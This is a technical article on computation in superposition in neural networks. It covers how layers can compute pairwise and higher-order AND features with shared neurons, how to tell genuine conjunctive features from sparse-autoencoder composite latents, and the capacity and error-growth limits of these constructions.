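# Computation in superposition and genuine conjunctive features: constructions, capacity limits and tests against dictionary artifacts

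## Two explanations for a latent that fires only when two features are present

Computation in superposition lets one layer of a neural network compute more results than it has neurons, with each neuron contributing to many results. Much of the theory concerns conjunctions, which are yes-or-no results of the form "A and B are both present". It is hard to tell whether trained networks compute conjunctions this way, because the usual tool for looking inside a network can show a conjunction that the network doesn't compute.

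Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, look for meaningful parts in those numbers. Many of them use a dictionary learner, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. People name a latent after the inputs on which it fires, and the name often combines several properties. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on a small language model. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, noted that the result had no single latent for English prepositions. It had one for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and another for prepositions in text about poetry.

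A dictionary learner run on a vision network might return a latent that fires on red circles but not on red squares or blue circles. One explanation is that the network computed "red AND circle": some of its neurons combined the two features, and its activations represent the result as a separate feature, called a conjunctive feature. The other explanation is that the network represents "red" and "circle" separately and never combines them, but the dictionary learner merged them into one latent because its training rewards short descriptions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent learned in place of "red" and "triangle". A latent that stands for two features firing together is a composite latent, whether or not the model also represents their conjunction.

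Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the same distinction between "features of the activations", which help describe a layer's statistics, and "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. Anyone who draws a circuit diagram from latents needs to know which kind they have, because in the merged case the diagram would show an AND gate that the network does not contain.

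### Features, superposition and interference

A feature here is a property of the input that a network's activations carry, usually a boolean one: the image contains something red, or it does not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in the space of activations. If m features have directions v₁ to vₘ and values x₁ to xₘ, the activation vector is

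h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ.

If a is the direction for "red" and b is the direction for "circle", a red circle produces the activation h = a + b. In this picture, activations are a linear function of the features, though the features may be complicated functions of the pixels.

Features are sparse when few of them are active at once. For example, a photograph shows only a handful of the thousands of things a vision network can recognise. The theory assumes that s, the maximum number of features active on any one input, is far smaller than m.

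Sparsity makes it possible to represent more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in a layer of d neurons, so if the layer represents m features and m exceeds d, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have dot product −1/2. The value of feature 1 is read by taking the dot product of the activation h with that feature's vector, v₁. This correctly gives 1 when only feature 1 is active, but when only feature 2 is active it gives −1/2 instead of 0, an error called interference. Replacing negative results with zero removes this error, so any single active feature is recovered exactly. When all three features are equally active, however, their vectors sum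 to zero, which is also the activation for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

The vector used for reading need not be the feature's own direction. A read-off vector rₖ is any vector whose dot product with the activations gives the value of feature k. Its output splits into a signal and a sum of interference terms:

rₖ·h = (rₖ·vₖ)xₖ + Σ (rₖ·vⱼ)xⱼ, summed over all j other than k.

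A good read-off vector makes the first bracket close to 1 and keeps the remaining sum small on every input that can occur.

A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition, because this can happen even when the features' directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes each of two neurons respond to both features, yet the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Their definition of superposition requires overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

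### A neuron can compute an AND, and so can a latent

The neurons in this theory apply the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies that function. For boolean inputs x₁ and x₂, a single neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 is an AND gate:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 if both are present, and 0 otherwise.

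A network could use one such neuron for each pair, which takes m(m−1)/2 neurons for m features, or 499,500 for a thousand features. Computation in superposition uses fewer neurons because the layer computes m' new features with d neurons, where m' is larger than d. Universal AND, or U-AND, is the task of making every pairwise AND linearly readable after one layer.

The dictionary learner that most of this literature uses is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), itself a small network. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the result:

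fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b₀) + βᵢ) and h ≈ b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i, βᵢ its bias, dᵢ its decoder direction and b₀ a shared offset. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, and the penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. A latent for "red" would ideally have decoder direction a and fire at strength 1 on red things. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and 8 billion training vectors. They said they were agnostic about whether a network is in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

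The encoder equation has the same form as the AND gate above. Suppose the network represents only a and b, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and set the offset b₀ to zero. A latent with encoder vector a + b and bias −1 outputs 0 on an empty input, 0 on a, 0 on b and 1 on a + b, so the AND is computed inside the SAE. Both explanations therefore predict a latent that fires whenever an input is both red and a circle, and only then. Looking at more inputs on which the latent fires cannot distinguish between them.

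### The extra vector

The two explanations imply different activations. Suppose the activations are three-dimensional, with a = (1, 0, 0) for "red", b = (0, 1, 0) for "circle" and c = (0, 0, 1) for their conjunction. Blue and square are represented as the absence of red and circle, respectively.

| Input | Model that only adds | Model with a conjunctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
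| Red square | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 1, 0), which is a + b | (1, 1, 1), which is a + b + c |

Only the last row differs. The vector c is the interaction term, which is what remains of the activation when both features are present after subtracting the separate effect of each. It is given by c = h(both) − h(red only) − h(circle only) + h(neither), where the last term corrects for subtracting the common background twice. An additive model has c = 0. A later section covers how to measure c in a real network, where it will overlap with many other directions.

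A nonzero interaction term c is necessary for a conjunctive feature but not sufficient. If a layer rescales every activation vector to length 1, a red circle gives (a + b)/√2, so c is about −0.29(a + b). This term only reduces the contributions of a and b. For a conjunctive feature, c must also have a component outside the span of a and b.

Both explanations can be true of the same latent. A dictionary learner run on the table's right-hand model could store the whole vector a + b + c as one entry. That latent would be composite, even though the model also represents the conjunction. Evidence that a latent is composite therefore doesn't settle whether c exists.

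The sum a + b already encodes that the object is red and round, but a network may still have reason to use capacity on c when a scene holds two objects. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that a plain sum records which features are present but not how they relate, so a duck perched on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck. Likewise, a red circle beside a blue square has the same sum as a blue circle beside a red square. One remedy they survey is to combine the two descriptions by multiplication. Each pair of features then gets its own direction, so m feature vectors become up to m² possible pair vectors, and the product of two booleans is their AND.

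*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives a reason for a network to represent conjunctions even when the input contains a single object. If a layer has one neuron for every colour-shape pair, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. If the layer instead has separate colour and shape neurons, no weighted sum of their values can do this, because the two wanted objects together have the same colours and shapes as the two unwanted ones. Conjunctions are therefore useful to a network whose task needs such selections, but not to one whose later layers treat colour and shape independently.

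### Separable is weaker than readable

Papers often say that a network "linearly represents" a feature, but the phrase can mean either of two conditions, one much stronger than the other. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines both.

A feature has a weak linear representation if some vector r satisfies r·h(x₁) < r·h(x₂) for every input x₁ that lacks the feature and every input x₂ that has it. A hyperplane then separates the two groups, though the gap between them can be arbitrarily small.

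Features f₁ to fₘ have an epsilon-linear representation if there are read-off vectors r₁ to rₘ such that, for every feature k and every admissible input x,

|rₖ·h(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε.

The read-off must return nearly 0 when the feature is absent and nearly 1 when it is present, whatever other features are active. The definition allows a constant term in the read-off.

The additive model satisfies the weak condition for "red AND circle". If r = a + b, the four rows of the table have values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold at 1.5 separates the red circle from the rest. So a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can score perfectly on a conjunction that the network never computed.

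It fails the stronger condition, and a short calculation gives the margin. Let g be any linear read-off with a constant term. On purely additive activations,

g(both) + g(neither) = g(red only) + g(circle only).

For a faithful AND, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0. The four errors must account for this difference, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more in size. The read-off (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 reaches this limit, with an error of exactly 1/4 in all four cases. An epsilon-linear representation of the AND with ε at or below 1/4 therefore requires an interaction term. At ε = 0.1, c must contribute more than 0.6 to the read-off's answer. The argument assumes that all four combinations occur while the rest of the input stays fixed, which is rare in natural data.

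The difference also affects what the next layer can compute. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each have a weak linear representation while their AND is not linearly separable after a further layer of neurons, because the gaps between the values for present and absent features can be too small. If the features are epsilon-linear, a neuron that computes ReLU(r₁·h + r₂·h − 1) outputs a value within 2ε of the true AND, so later layers can use the result.

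### Three claims inside the word "genuine"

A researcher who calls a conjunction genuine may mean that one can read it from the activations, that the layer's learned weights produce it, or that later layers use it. These claims are partly independent, and each requires different evidence.

Whether a feature can be read from activations depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, where each is present independently with probability p. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance of each feature however small p is. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are present, and the share of variance it explains approaches 1 as p shrinks. So a feature can score poorly with a linear decoder even though a nonlinear one recovers it well. For conjunctions, the main risk is instead reading too much into a nonlinear decoder's success. A single ReLU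 neuron recovers "red AND circle" exactly from a + b, so this success is not evidence about c. Even a successful linear probe can mislead about what a network's features are. In the layer with one neuron per colour-shape pair, a probe for "red" succeeds by adding up the red pairs, but Olah thinks it wrong to say that such a layer has a "red" feature.

To say that learned weights produced c is to make a claim about where c came from. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already gives epsilon-linear representations of all pairwise ANDs on sparse inputs, so an interaction term can be present and readable in an untrained network.

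To say that a network uses a feature is to make a claim about what later layers do with it. Apollo Research describes a layer of ten neurons that a network uses to approximate a function such as x². The output weights read one direction in the ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products of the calculation. A dictionary learner trained on the ten activations cannot tell which direction the output weights read. Similarly, trained weights might produce a conjunction while computing something else, without any later layer reading it.

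Activations from one layer will not settle the last of these claims, and sometimes they don't even determine which features are the "true" ones. In one experiment in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, every input combined one feature from each of two sets, always at equal strength, and the SAEs mostly learned the pairs. A commenter objected that the pairs were the natural axes of that dataset, and a co-author of the post agreed that the SAE was not really learning "composed features" there. Apollo Research adds that the opposite error is also possible, since a dictionary may learn colour and shape separately because that description is sparser, while the model computes with the pairs.

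Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. Applied to the red-circle latent, the levels come out as follows.

| Level | Name | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Representation | Some decoder predicts "red circle" from the activations better than a guess made without them |
| L2 | Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the value to a stated accuracy |
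| L3 | Identification | The method finds the direction c itself, up to sign and scale |
| L4 | Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations |
| L5 | Causal deployment | Removing or adding the conjunction changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6 | Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions, inside the model and at its output, that nobody used in building it |

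Readability is a claim about average squared (L2) error, and for a conjunction it is informative only if the decoder is linear. With a linear decoder, average accuracy separates the two models sharply when features are rare. If red and circle occur independently with probability p, the best linear prediction of their AND from additive activations explains 2p/(1 + p) of its variance, which is two thirds at p = 1/2 and about 2% at p = 0.01. A high score is therefore evidence for an interaction term when features are rare, but much weaker evidence when they are common.

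Use by later layers corresponds to L5. An intervention counts as evidence only if it targets c, because pushing the activations along a composite latent's direction a + b adds redness and roundness, and either could change the output alone. L4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dictionary that fuses "red" and "circle" can rebuild a + b perfectly and so leave the model's behavior unchanged.

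No level is specifically for the claim that learned weights produce the conjunction. L3 supplies the direction whose origin is in question. An explanation of how the layer's weights compute it belongs at L6, because it should predict how c changes when someone edits those weights or their inputs. Shi and colleagues treat the levels as commitments to kinds of evidence and deny that they form a universal chain of implications, so a successful intervention at L5 does not establish that training built the conjunction.

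## Computing every pairwise AND with shared neurons

A layer with one AND neuron for every pair of inputs solves U-AND without errors, but its width grows with the square of m, so a million inputs need about 500 billion neurons. Nearly all of these neurons output 0 when few inputs are active. For example, three active inputs form three pairs, so only three neurons output 1.

Hänni and colleagues use this idle capacity by having each neuron help compute the ANDs of many pairs. Their first theorem concerns a single ReLU layer that receives m boolean inputs, each on its own coordinate, with at most s active at once. For any fixed s and error ε, such a layer can ε-linearly represent all m(m−1)/2 ANDs with a width that grows only as a power of log m.

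### Random subsets and averaged read-offs

Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs. Each subset includes each input independently with the same small probability p. The neuron has weight 1 on the inputs in its subset, weight 0 on all other inputs, and bias −1. If k inputs in its subset are active, it outputs ReLU(k − 1), which is 0 when k is 0 or 1, 1 when k is 2, and 2 when k is 3.

One such neuron is poor evidence for "A AND B", because any two active inputs in its subset make it fire. Averaging over all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B fixes this. All of these neurons fire when A and B are both active, but if two other inputs are active instead, only the few whose subsets also contain those two fire, so the average stays near zero.

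Suppose exactly three neurons' subsets contain both A and B, namely {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}.

| Active inputs | {A, B, C} | {A, B, D} | {A, B, E} | Average | True value of A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

The first neuron gives a false alarm on A and C, but averaging it with the other two reduces the error. With 25 neurons instead of three, the same false alarm would add only 0.04 to the average.

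An average is a weighted sum of activations, so it is a linear read-off. If n neurons contain both A and B, the read-off vector for that pair has the entry 1/n for each of them and 0 for every other neuron. Each pair has its own read-off vector, but all the vectors are applied to the same d neurons.

### The proof

The proof depends on how many neurons contain a given group of inputs. On average, pd neurons contain A, p²d contain both A and B, and p³d contain A, B and a third input C. About a fraction p of the neurons that contain both A and B also contain C, and in those neurons C is indistinguishable from A or B.

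When a neuron's subset contains both A and B, the neuron's output depends on how many of the two are active and on N, the number of other active inputs in the subset.

| Active members of the pair | Neuron's output | Correct value | Mean error with s active inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + N | 1 | (s − 2)p |
| One | N | 0 | (s − 1)p |
| Neither | ReLU(N − 1) | 0 | about s(s − 1)p²/2 |

When one member of the pair is active, the neuron fires wrongly if its subset contains even one other active input. When neither is active, the subset must contain at least two other active inputs, so that error is proportional to p² and much smaller. No error is negative, so the average never falls below the true AND.

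A small p is better by these formulas, but if p is too small, many pairs share no neurons. If p were 1/√d, the expected number of shared neurons per pair, p²d, would be 1. More than a third of all pairs would then share none, and their read-offs would have nothing to average. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log² m / √d, which raises the expected number to log⁴ m.

That number is large enough that, with high probability, every pair has between half and one and a half times its expected number of neurons. Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent yes-or-no events strays far from its mean. Here it shows that a particular pair falls outside this range with probability at most 2·exp(−log⁴ m / 12), which shrinks faster than any power of m. Since there are fewer than m² pairs, the probability that any of them falls outside the range also goes to zero. A similar argument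 limits the number of neurons that contain any given three inputs.

With this p, Hänni and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of s³ log⁴ m / d when neither member of the pair is active, and by a multiple of s² log² m / √d otherwise. In terms of p these are s³p² and s²p. They exceed the mean errors in the table because the proof multiplies the number of neurons that misfire by the largest output that any of them could have. For fixed s, the proof then adopts a looser combined bound, proportional to log⁴ m / √d. Setting this equal to ε gives the width:

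d = Θ(log⁸ m / ε²),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A random draw of the subsets satisfies the bound with probability close to 1, so a suitable layer exists, and nearly every draw produces one.

### A layer with a thousand inputs

Let m = 1,000, d = 10,000, p = 0.05 and s = 3. The layer has to represent 499,500 ANDs, about 50 for every neuron. Each neuron reads about 50 inputs, which form about 1,250 pairs. Each input appears in about 500 neurons, each pair in about 25, and each group of three inputs in 1.25 on average.

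The formulas above give the mean errors. If both members of the pair are active, there is one other active input, and the average read-off is 1.05 instead of 1. If only one member is active, there are two others, and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. If neither is active, the average is about 0.0075 instead of 0. All three mean errors are positive, so subtracting 0.05 from each read-off leaves them at most 0.05 in size.

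On average, then, the shared neurons do much better than the best linear read-off of the raw inputs, with its error of 0.25.

When only one feature is active, no neuron has two active inputs, so the activation vector is zero. When A and B are both active, about 25 neurons output 1 and the rest output 0. The interaction term for A and B is therefore the whole activation vector, and the layer has computed their conjunction into superposition. Because the output contains only conjunctions, a network that uses A by itself in later layers must carry it around this one.

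Half a million of these vectors have to fit into 10,000 dimensions, so they overlap. The vectors for "A AND B" and "A AND C" share about 1.25 of their 25 neurons, which gives a cosine of about 0.05. For pairs with no shared input, such as "A AND B" and "C AND D", the average cosine is about 0.0025. Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, a read-off for one AND picks up little from the others.

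Whether such a layer computes 10,000 things or 499,500 depends on what is counted. Each of its 10,000 neurons computes a function of the form "how many inputs in this subset are active, minus one". The 499,500 ANDs are read off as weighted sums of those 10,000 numbers, so the read-offs cannot all vary independently. The ANDs themselves don't vary independently either, since no more than three can be true at once. The argument for counting ANDs is that a later layer can use any of them to good accuracy with one weighted sum, whereas the subsets are random and their counts are of no use in themselves. This randomness also makes the layer hard to interpret from its neurons, because a researcher who collected the inputs that activate one neuron would find an arbitrary mixture of about 1,250 pairs.

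### The worst pairs

Individual errors vary widely around the mean. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, treats the interference on each neuron as an independent binomial variable and divides its variance by the number of neurons averaged, about p²d. In the thousand-input layer with one member of the pair active, this gives a variance of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 25 = 0.0038, or a standard deviation of about 0.06. A read-off that should be 0 is therefore typically between 0.04 and 0.16.

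Some inputs produce far larger errors. If A and B share exactly 25 neurons, an average third input appears in 1.25 of them, but of the 998 possible third inputs, the two that overlap most are likely to appear in about six and five. If those two are active with A while B is absent, the read-off for "A AND B" is about 11/25, or 0.44.

Some pairs also share too few neurons by chance. Among 499,500 pairs, the one with the fewest will share only about six. We should expect about two other inputs to each appear in three of those six neurons. When these two inputs are active along with A, the read-off is (3 + 3)/6 = 1, the same as for a true AND. An epsilon-linear representation must have a small error for every pair on every admissible input, so this layer does not qualify for any useful ε, even though its average errors are small.

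The theorem needs its logarithmic factors to cover these cases, and a simple inequality shows how large those factors are. For a given pair, a third input's share is the fraction of the pair's neurons that also contain that input. When only one member of the pair is active, the error is the sum of the shares of the other active inputs, of which there are at most s − 1. When both are active, the error is the sum of at most s − 2 shares. When neither is active, a neuron's output is at most the number of active inputs in its subset after any one active input is left out, so the error is again at most the sum of s − 1 shares. For s = 3, every error stays below 0.1 if every share is below 0.05.

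With p = 0.025, Chernoff's inequality gives a width at which all shares are below 0.05 in at least 98% of random draws:

| Inputs m | Neurons with one per pair | Sufficient neurons with random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4.5 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 6 million |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 9 million |
| 100 million | 5 million billion | 12 million |

The guaranteed version is nine times as wide as the layer with one neuron per pair at a thousand inputs, but about 55,000 times narrower at a million. From the top row to the bottom, the number of pairs grows by a factor of ten billion, while the width less than triples. At a hundred million inputs, the layer has fewer neurons than inputs. A better choice of p or of read-off would reduce these widths, but they show that the advantage over separate neurons begins at a few thousand inputs if every read-off has to be accurate.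 A network that tolerates occasional large errors can benefit with far fewer inputs, as in the layer with 10,000 neurons.

The table holds p fixed, so the width grows in proportion to log m, but with a factor of 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². The published formula, log⁸ m / ε², comes from letting p shrink as the layer widens and from generous rounding in the proof, and it is a poor guide to actual sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² raises this to 2.5 × 10¹², five times as many neurons as using one per pair. Natural logarithms would make the figure about 19 times smaller, and the theorem does not specify the constant factor. The theorem describes how the width grows for very large m, so Shi and colleagues ask for an analysis at finite width before anyone treats the result as a practical estimate.

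### Where the construction fails

**Dense inputs.** A neuron works as an AND gate only when its inputs are sparse. If A and B are in the neuron's subset and no other input in it is active, the neuron outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the AND. If N ≥ 1 other inputs are active, the sum is already at or above the threshold, so the neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ + N − 1. This is linear in x₁ and x₂, so the neuron's contribution to the interaction term drops from 1 to 0.

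When t other inputs are active, a fraction (1 − p)ᵗ of a pair's neurons still work as AND gates, on average. In the thousand-input layer this is 95% for one other input, 36% for twenty and about 5% for sixty. The read-off also becomes less accurate. With s = 20 and only A active from the pair, its mean is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, close to the value that should indicate a true AND. With both active it is 1.9. The constant needed to correct these values depends on how many inputs are active, which varies from one example to the next.

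A smaller p reduces the error but requires more width. To keep the mean error below ε, p must be at most about ε/s, and d must then grow at least as fast as s² to leave the same number of neurons per pair. The theorem avoids this problem by holding s fixed while m grows.

Trained networks seem to have a related limit on the number of active inputs. Newgas trained small networks on U-AND with 100 inputs, and from about 10 active inputs upward they began to settle on degenerate solutions, particularly when the layer had no more neurons than inputs. In one of these solutions, the output for each pair was roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which adds the inputs without computing their AND. These networks did not use random 0/1 subsets, so the threshold of 10 does not carry over to the construction.

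**Recurring third inputs.** A neuron whose subset contains A, B and C cannot distinguish "A AND B" from "A AND C" or "B AND C", and it outputs 2 when all three are active. Averaging works because different neurons contain different third inputs. But the subsets are drawn at random only once, so C appears in the same share of the neurons that contain A and B on every input. If C nearly always accompanies A in the data, the read-off for "A AND B" will be too high by that share nearly every time A appears. The theorem covers this case because it holds for all inputs with at most s active features. Average error over independent features doesn't reflect it, so a layer with low average error can still be wrong repeatedly on the combinations that occur most often.

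The construction requires inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, and it can fail when features vary in strength. A single input of strength 2 gives ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so it activates every neuron connected to it even when no other input is active. Two inputs of strength 0.5 give ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, so the layer misses their conjunction. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to boolean features among the limits of their framework, and consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks is sparse.

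The proof builds each read-off vector from the list of neurons that contain both inputs. As Shi and colleagues note, the theorem shows that suitable weights and read-offs exist. It does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights, or that a probe trained on a finite sample of activations will find the read-offs.

### ANDs of three or more inputs

The same layer computes ANDs of n inputs after a change of bias. In Lemma 5, Hänni and colleagues replace the bias −1 with −(n − 1), so a neuron fires only when at least n inputs in its subset are active. They read off the AND of a group of n inputs by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain the whole group.

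If n − 1 members of the group are active, one other active input in the subset produces a false alarm, and the mean error is about p for each such input. If n − 2 members are active, a false alarm requires two other active inputs, and the error is proportional to p². Near misses are therefore the main source of error, as they were for pairs.

Width is the harder constraint, because only pⁿd neurons contain a given group of n inputs. To have 25 neurons for every group at p = 0.05, a layer needs 10,000 neurons for n = 2, 200,000 for n = 3 and 4 million for n = 4. Each additional input in the group multiplies the width by 1/p, here 20. The number of conjunctions rises faster. A thousand inputs have about 166 million triples and 41 billion groups of four. The ratio of ANDs to neurons therefore rises from about 50 for pairs to about 830 for triples and 10,000 for groups of four. As with pairs,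 25 neurons per group keep the average error small but don't guarantee a small error for the worst groups.

Lemma 5 gives the required width as n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but its proof supports this only for n = 2. The proof sets p = log² m / d^(1/n), and the error is at least on the order of p, so keeping the error below ε requires a width of about (log² m / ε)ⁿ. The factor from ε, (1/ε)ⁿ, grows exponentially with n. For triples at ε = 0.1, it is 1,000 instead of the 100 given by the lemma's 1/ε². For any fixed n and ε, the width is still a power of log m, so one layer can compute far more n-way ANDs than it has neurons.

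Neurons with bias −1 can also yield three-way ANDs if the layer is wide enough for many of them to contain all three inputs. Let R be the average over the neurons that contain A, B and C. Apart from interference, R is 2 when all three are active, 1 when two are, and 0 otherwise. Then

(A AND B) + (A AND C) + (B AND C) − R

equals 3 − 2 = 1 when all three inputs are active, 1 − 1 = 0 when two are, and 0 in the remaining cases. The neurons that caused confusion between pairs thus carry the information needed for triples. The thousand-input layer is too narrow for this, with an average of 1.25 neurons per triple, whereas the layer in the table with 9 million neurons has about 140.

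Every boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes, single inputs and a constant. For example, "at least two of A, B and C" is the sum of the three pairwise ANDs minus twice the three-way AND. Hänni and colleagues use this to read the outputs of small logical circuits from a single layer, with a separate block of neurons for each size of AND.

The errors in such a sum add up. The weights in the example are 1, 1, 1 and −2, so if each AND is accurate to ε, the result may be off by up to 5ε. A function of n inputs can involve as many as 2ⁿ terms, so a single layer soon becomes impractical as n grows. Computing a larger function in stages would keep each stage small. However, the second layer would receive the first layer's ANDs along overlapping directions, and the theorem assumes that every input has its own coordinate.

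## Keeping inputs and outputs compressed through many layers

A layer in the middle of a network receives d activations that represent more than d features along overlapping directions, rather than each feature on its own coordinate. It must output d activations from which the next layer can recover the new features. The task is harder because every feature reaches the neurons mixed with interference from the others, and any error in the layer's outputs becomes part of the next layer's input.

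### Reading superposed inputs

In Theorem 2, Hänni and colleagues keep the random subsets of the basic construction and change only how the neurons read their inputs. Suppose the features have nearly perpendicular unit directions v₁ to vₘ. The dot product vₖ·h is then close to xₖ, so a neuron can add up these dot products for the features in its subset, subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. The sum of these dot products equals the dot product of h with the sum of the subset's feature directions. The neuron can therefore use that summed vector as its weights, and the network never has to hold the m separate values.

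The d outputs are also compressed, because together they represent all m(m−1)/2 ANDs. By the theorem, for fixed s, some choice of directions and weights gives an ε-linear representation of every pairwise AND with a width of order √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The width grew only as a power of log m when each input had its own coordinate, so the factor √m comes from superposing the inputs.

The abstract of the same paper gives a larger width for this task, of order m^(2/3). The appendix derives that exponent for a different layer, which corrects errors, but the calculation applies to any neuron that reads many superposed features. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so one active feature disturbs the read-off of every other feature by about that much. If each subset includes a fraction 1/√d of the features, a neuron adds up m/√d read-offs. Their errors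 have random signs, so the total grows with the square root of their number:

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4).

The neuron has to distinguish two active inputs from one, so this total must stay well below 1. That requires d to be well above m^(2/3).

Constant factors also affect how many inputs a layer can handle. In a layer of 10,000 neurons that each read 5% of the features, with three features active, the typical error at a neuron is about 0.12 for 1,000 features, 0.39 for 10,000 and 1.2 for 100,000. The last error is larger than the gap between one active input and two. A layer of this size could therefore handle perhaps ten or twenty thousand superposed inputs, although solving m^(2/3) = 10,000 gives a million.

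At a width of √m, the formula gives an error of d^(1/4), which grows as the layer widens. Hänni and colleagues write that careful tracking of the errors leads to a width of √m, but their appendix supports this only with a one-line argument from a theorem about different weights. Other read-offs might still achieve that width. Their theorem on random weights, for example, uses read-offs that draw on every neuron, and it allows m to be any fixed power of d. For random subsets with averaged read-offs, a width of m^(2/3) is safer.

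### How errors grow with depth

An AND neuron that reads two features with errors of up to ε can be off by 2ε, so a neuron in the next layer that reads two such results can be off by 4ε. An error of 0.01 could therefore reach 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to distinguish a 0 from a 1. The ReLU doesn't prevent this because it passes errors on in full above its threshold.

The next layer has even more difficulty using a feature whose values leave no gap between present and absent. In Theorem 9, Hänni and colleagues consider inputs (x₁, x₂) that fill the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Feature 1 is present when x₁ > 0 and feature 2 when x₂ > 0, so both have a weak linear representation. However, a layer with finite weights changes its outputs only gradually. Two points on either side of x₁ = 0 can be arbitrarily close, so the layer gives them nearly the same outputs. No weighted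 sum of neurons can therefore be near 0 on one side and near 1 on the other.

The theorem makes a stronger claim: after a layer of neurons, no hyperplane separates the inputs that have both features from the rest. The published example doesn't establish this. Three neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂ as

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which is positive exactly when both features are present.

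The claim holds if we change the example slightly so that feature 2 also counts as present when x₂ = 0. No continuous score can then rank every input with both features above every other input. The point (1, 0) has both features, but points just below it do not. The point (0, 1) lacks feature 1, but points just to its right have both features. The points just right of (0, 1) would have to score higher than the points just below (1, 0), so by continuity (0, 1) would score at least as high as (1, 0). This contradicts the ranking, which requires (1, 0) to score higher because it has both features.

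The construction in Theorem 6 avoids accumulated error by computing the whole circuit in a single layer, with a block of neurons for each size of AND. But an output of a circuit with L layers of two-input gates can depend on up to 2^L inputs, so the layer needs 31 blocks for a circuit of depth 5 and 1,023 for depth 10. Deeper circuits therefore need several layers and a way to remove errors between them.

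### A layer that rounds

Rounding every feature to 0 or 1 would remove the errors, but rounding is nonlinear, so it has to happen in neurons, and there are fewer neurons than features. The error-correction layer in Lemma 7 rounds sums of features instead. It works in three steps.

1. Each feature gets a new random code, which consists of about √(d/s) neurons with a sign of +1 or −1 for each.
2. Each neuron adds up the approximate values of the features whose codes include it, using those signs. If the values were exact, the sum would be a whole number.
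3. The layer rounds each sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

If the total error at a neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes all of it. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) handles the step from 0 to 1, since it is 0 up to x = 1/3, climbs to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Rounding between −2 and 2 takes four such steps, or eight ReLUs, for each of the d sums.

An error remains from features that share neurons. With d = 10,000 and s = 4, each code has about 50 neurons, and two codes share 0.25 neurons on average. The next layer reads a feature by averaging over its 50 neurons with the right signs, so one shared neuron shifts the result by 1/50, or 0.02. This error doesn't depend on how large the errors were before rounding. In general it is about √(s/d), up to a logarithmic factor.

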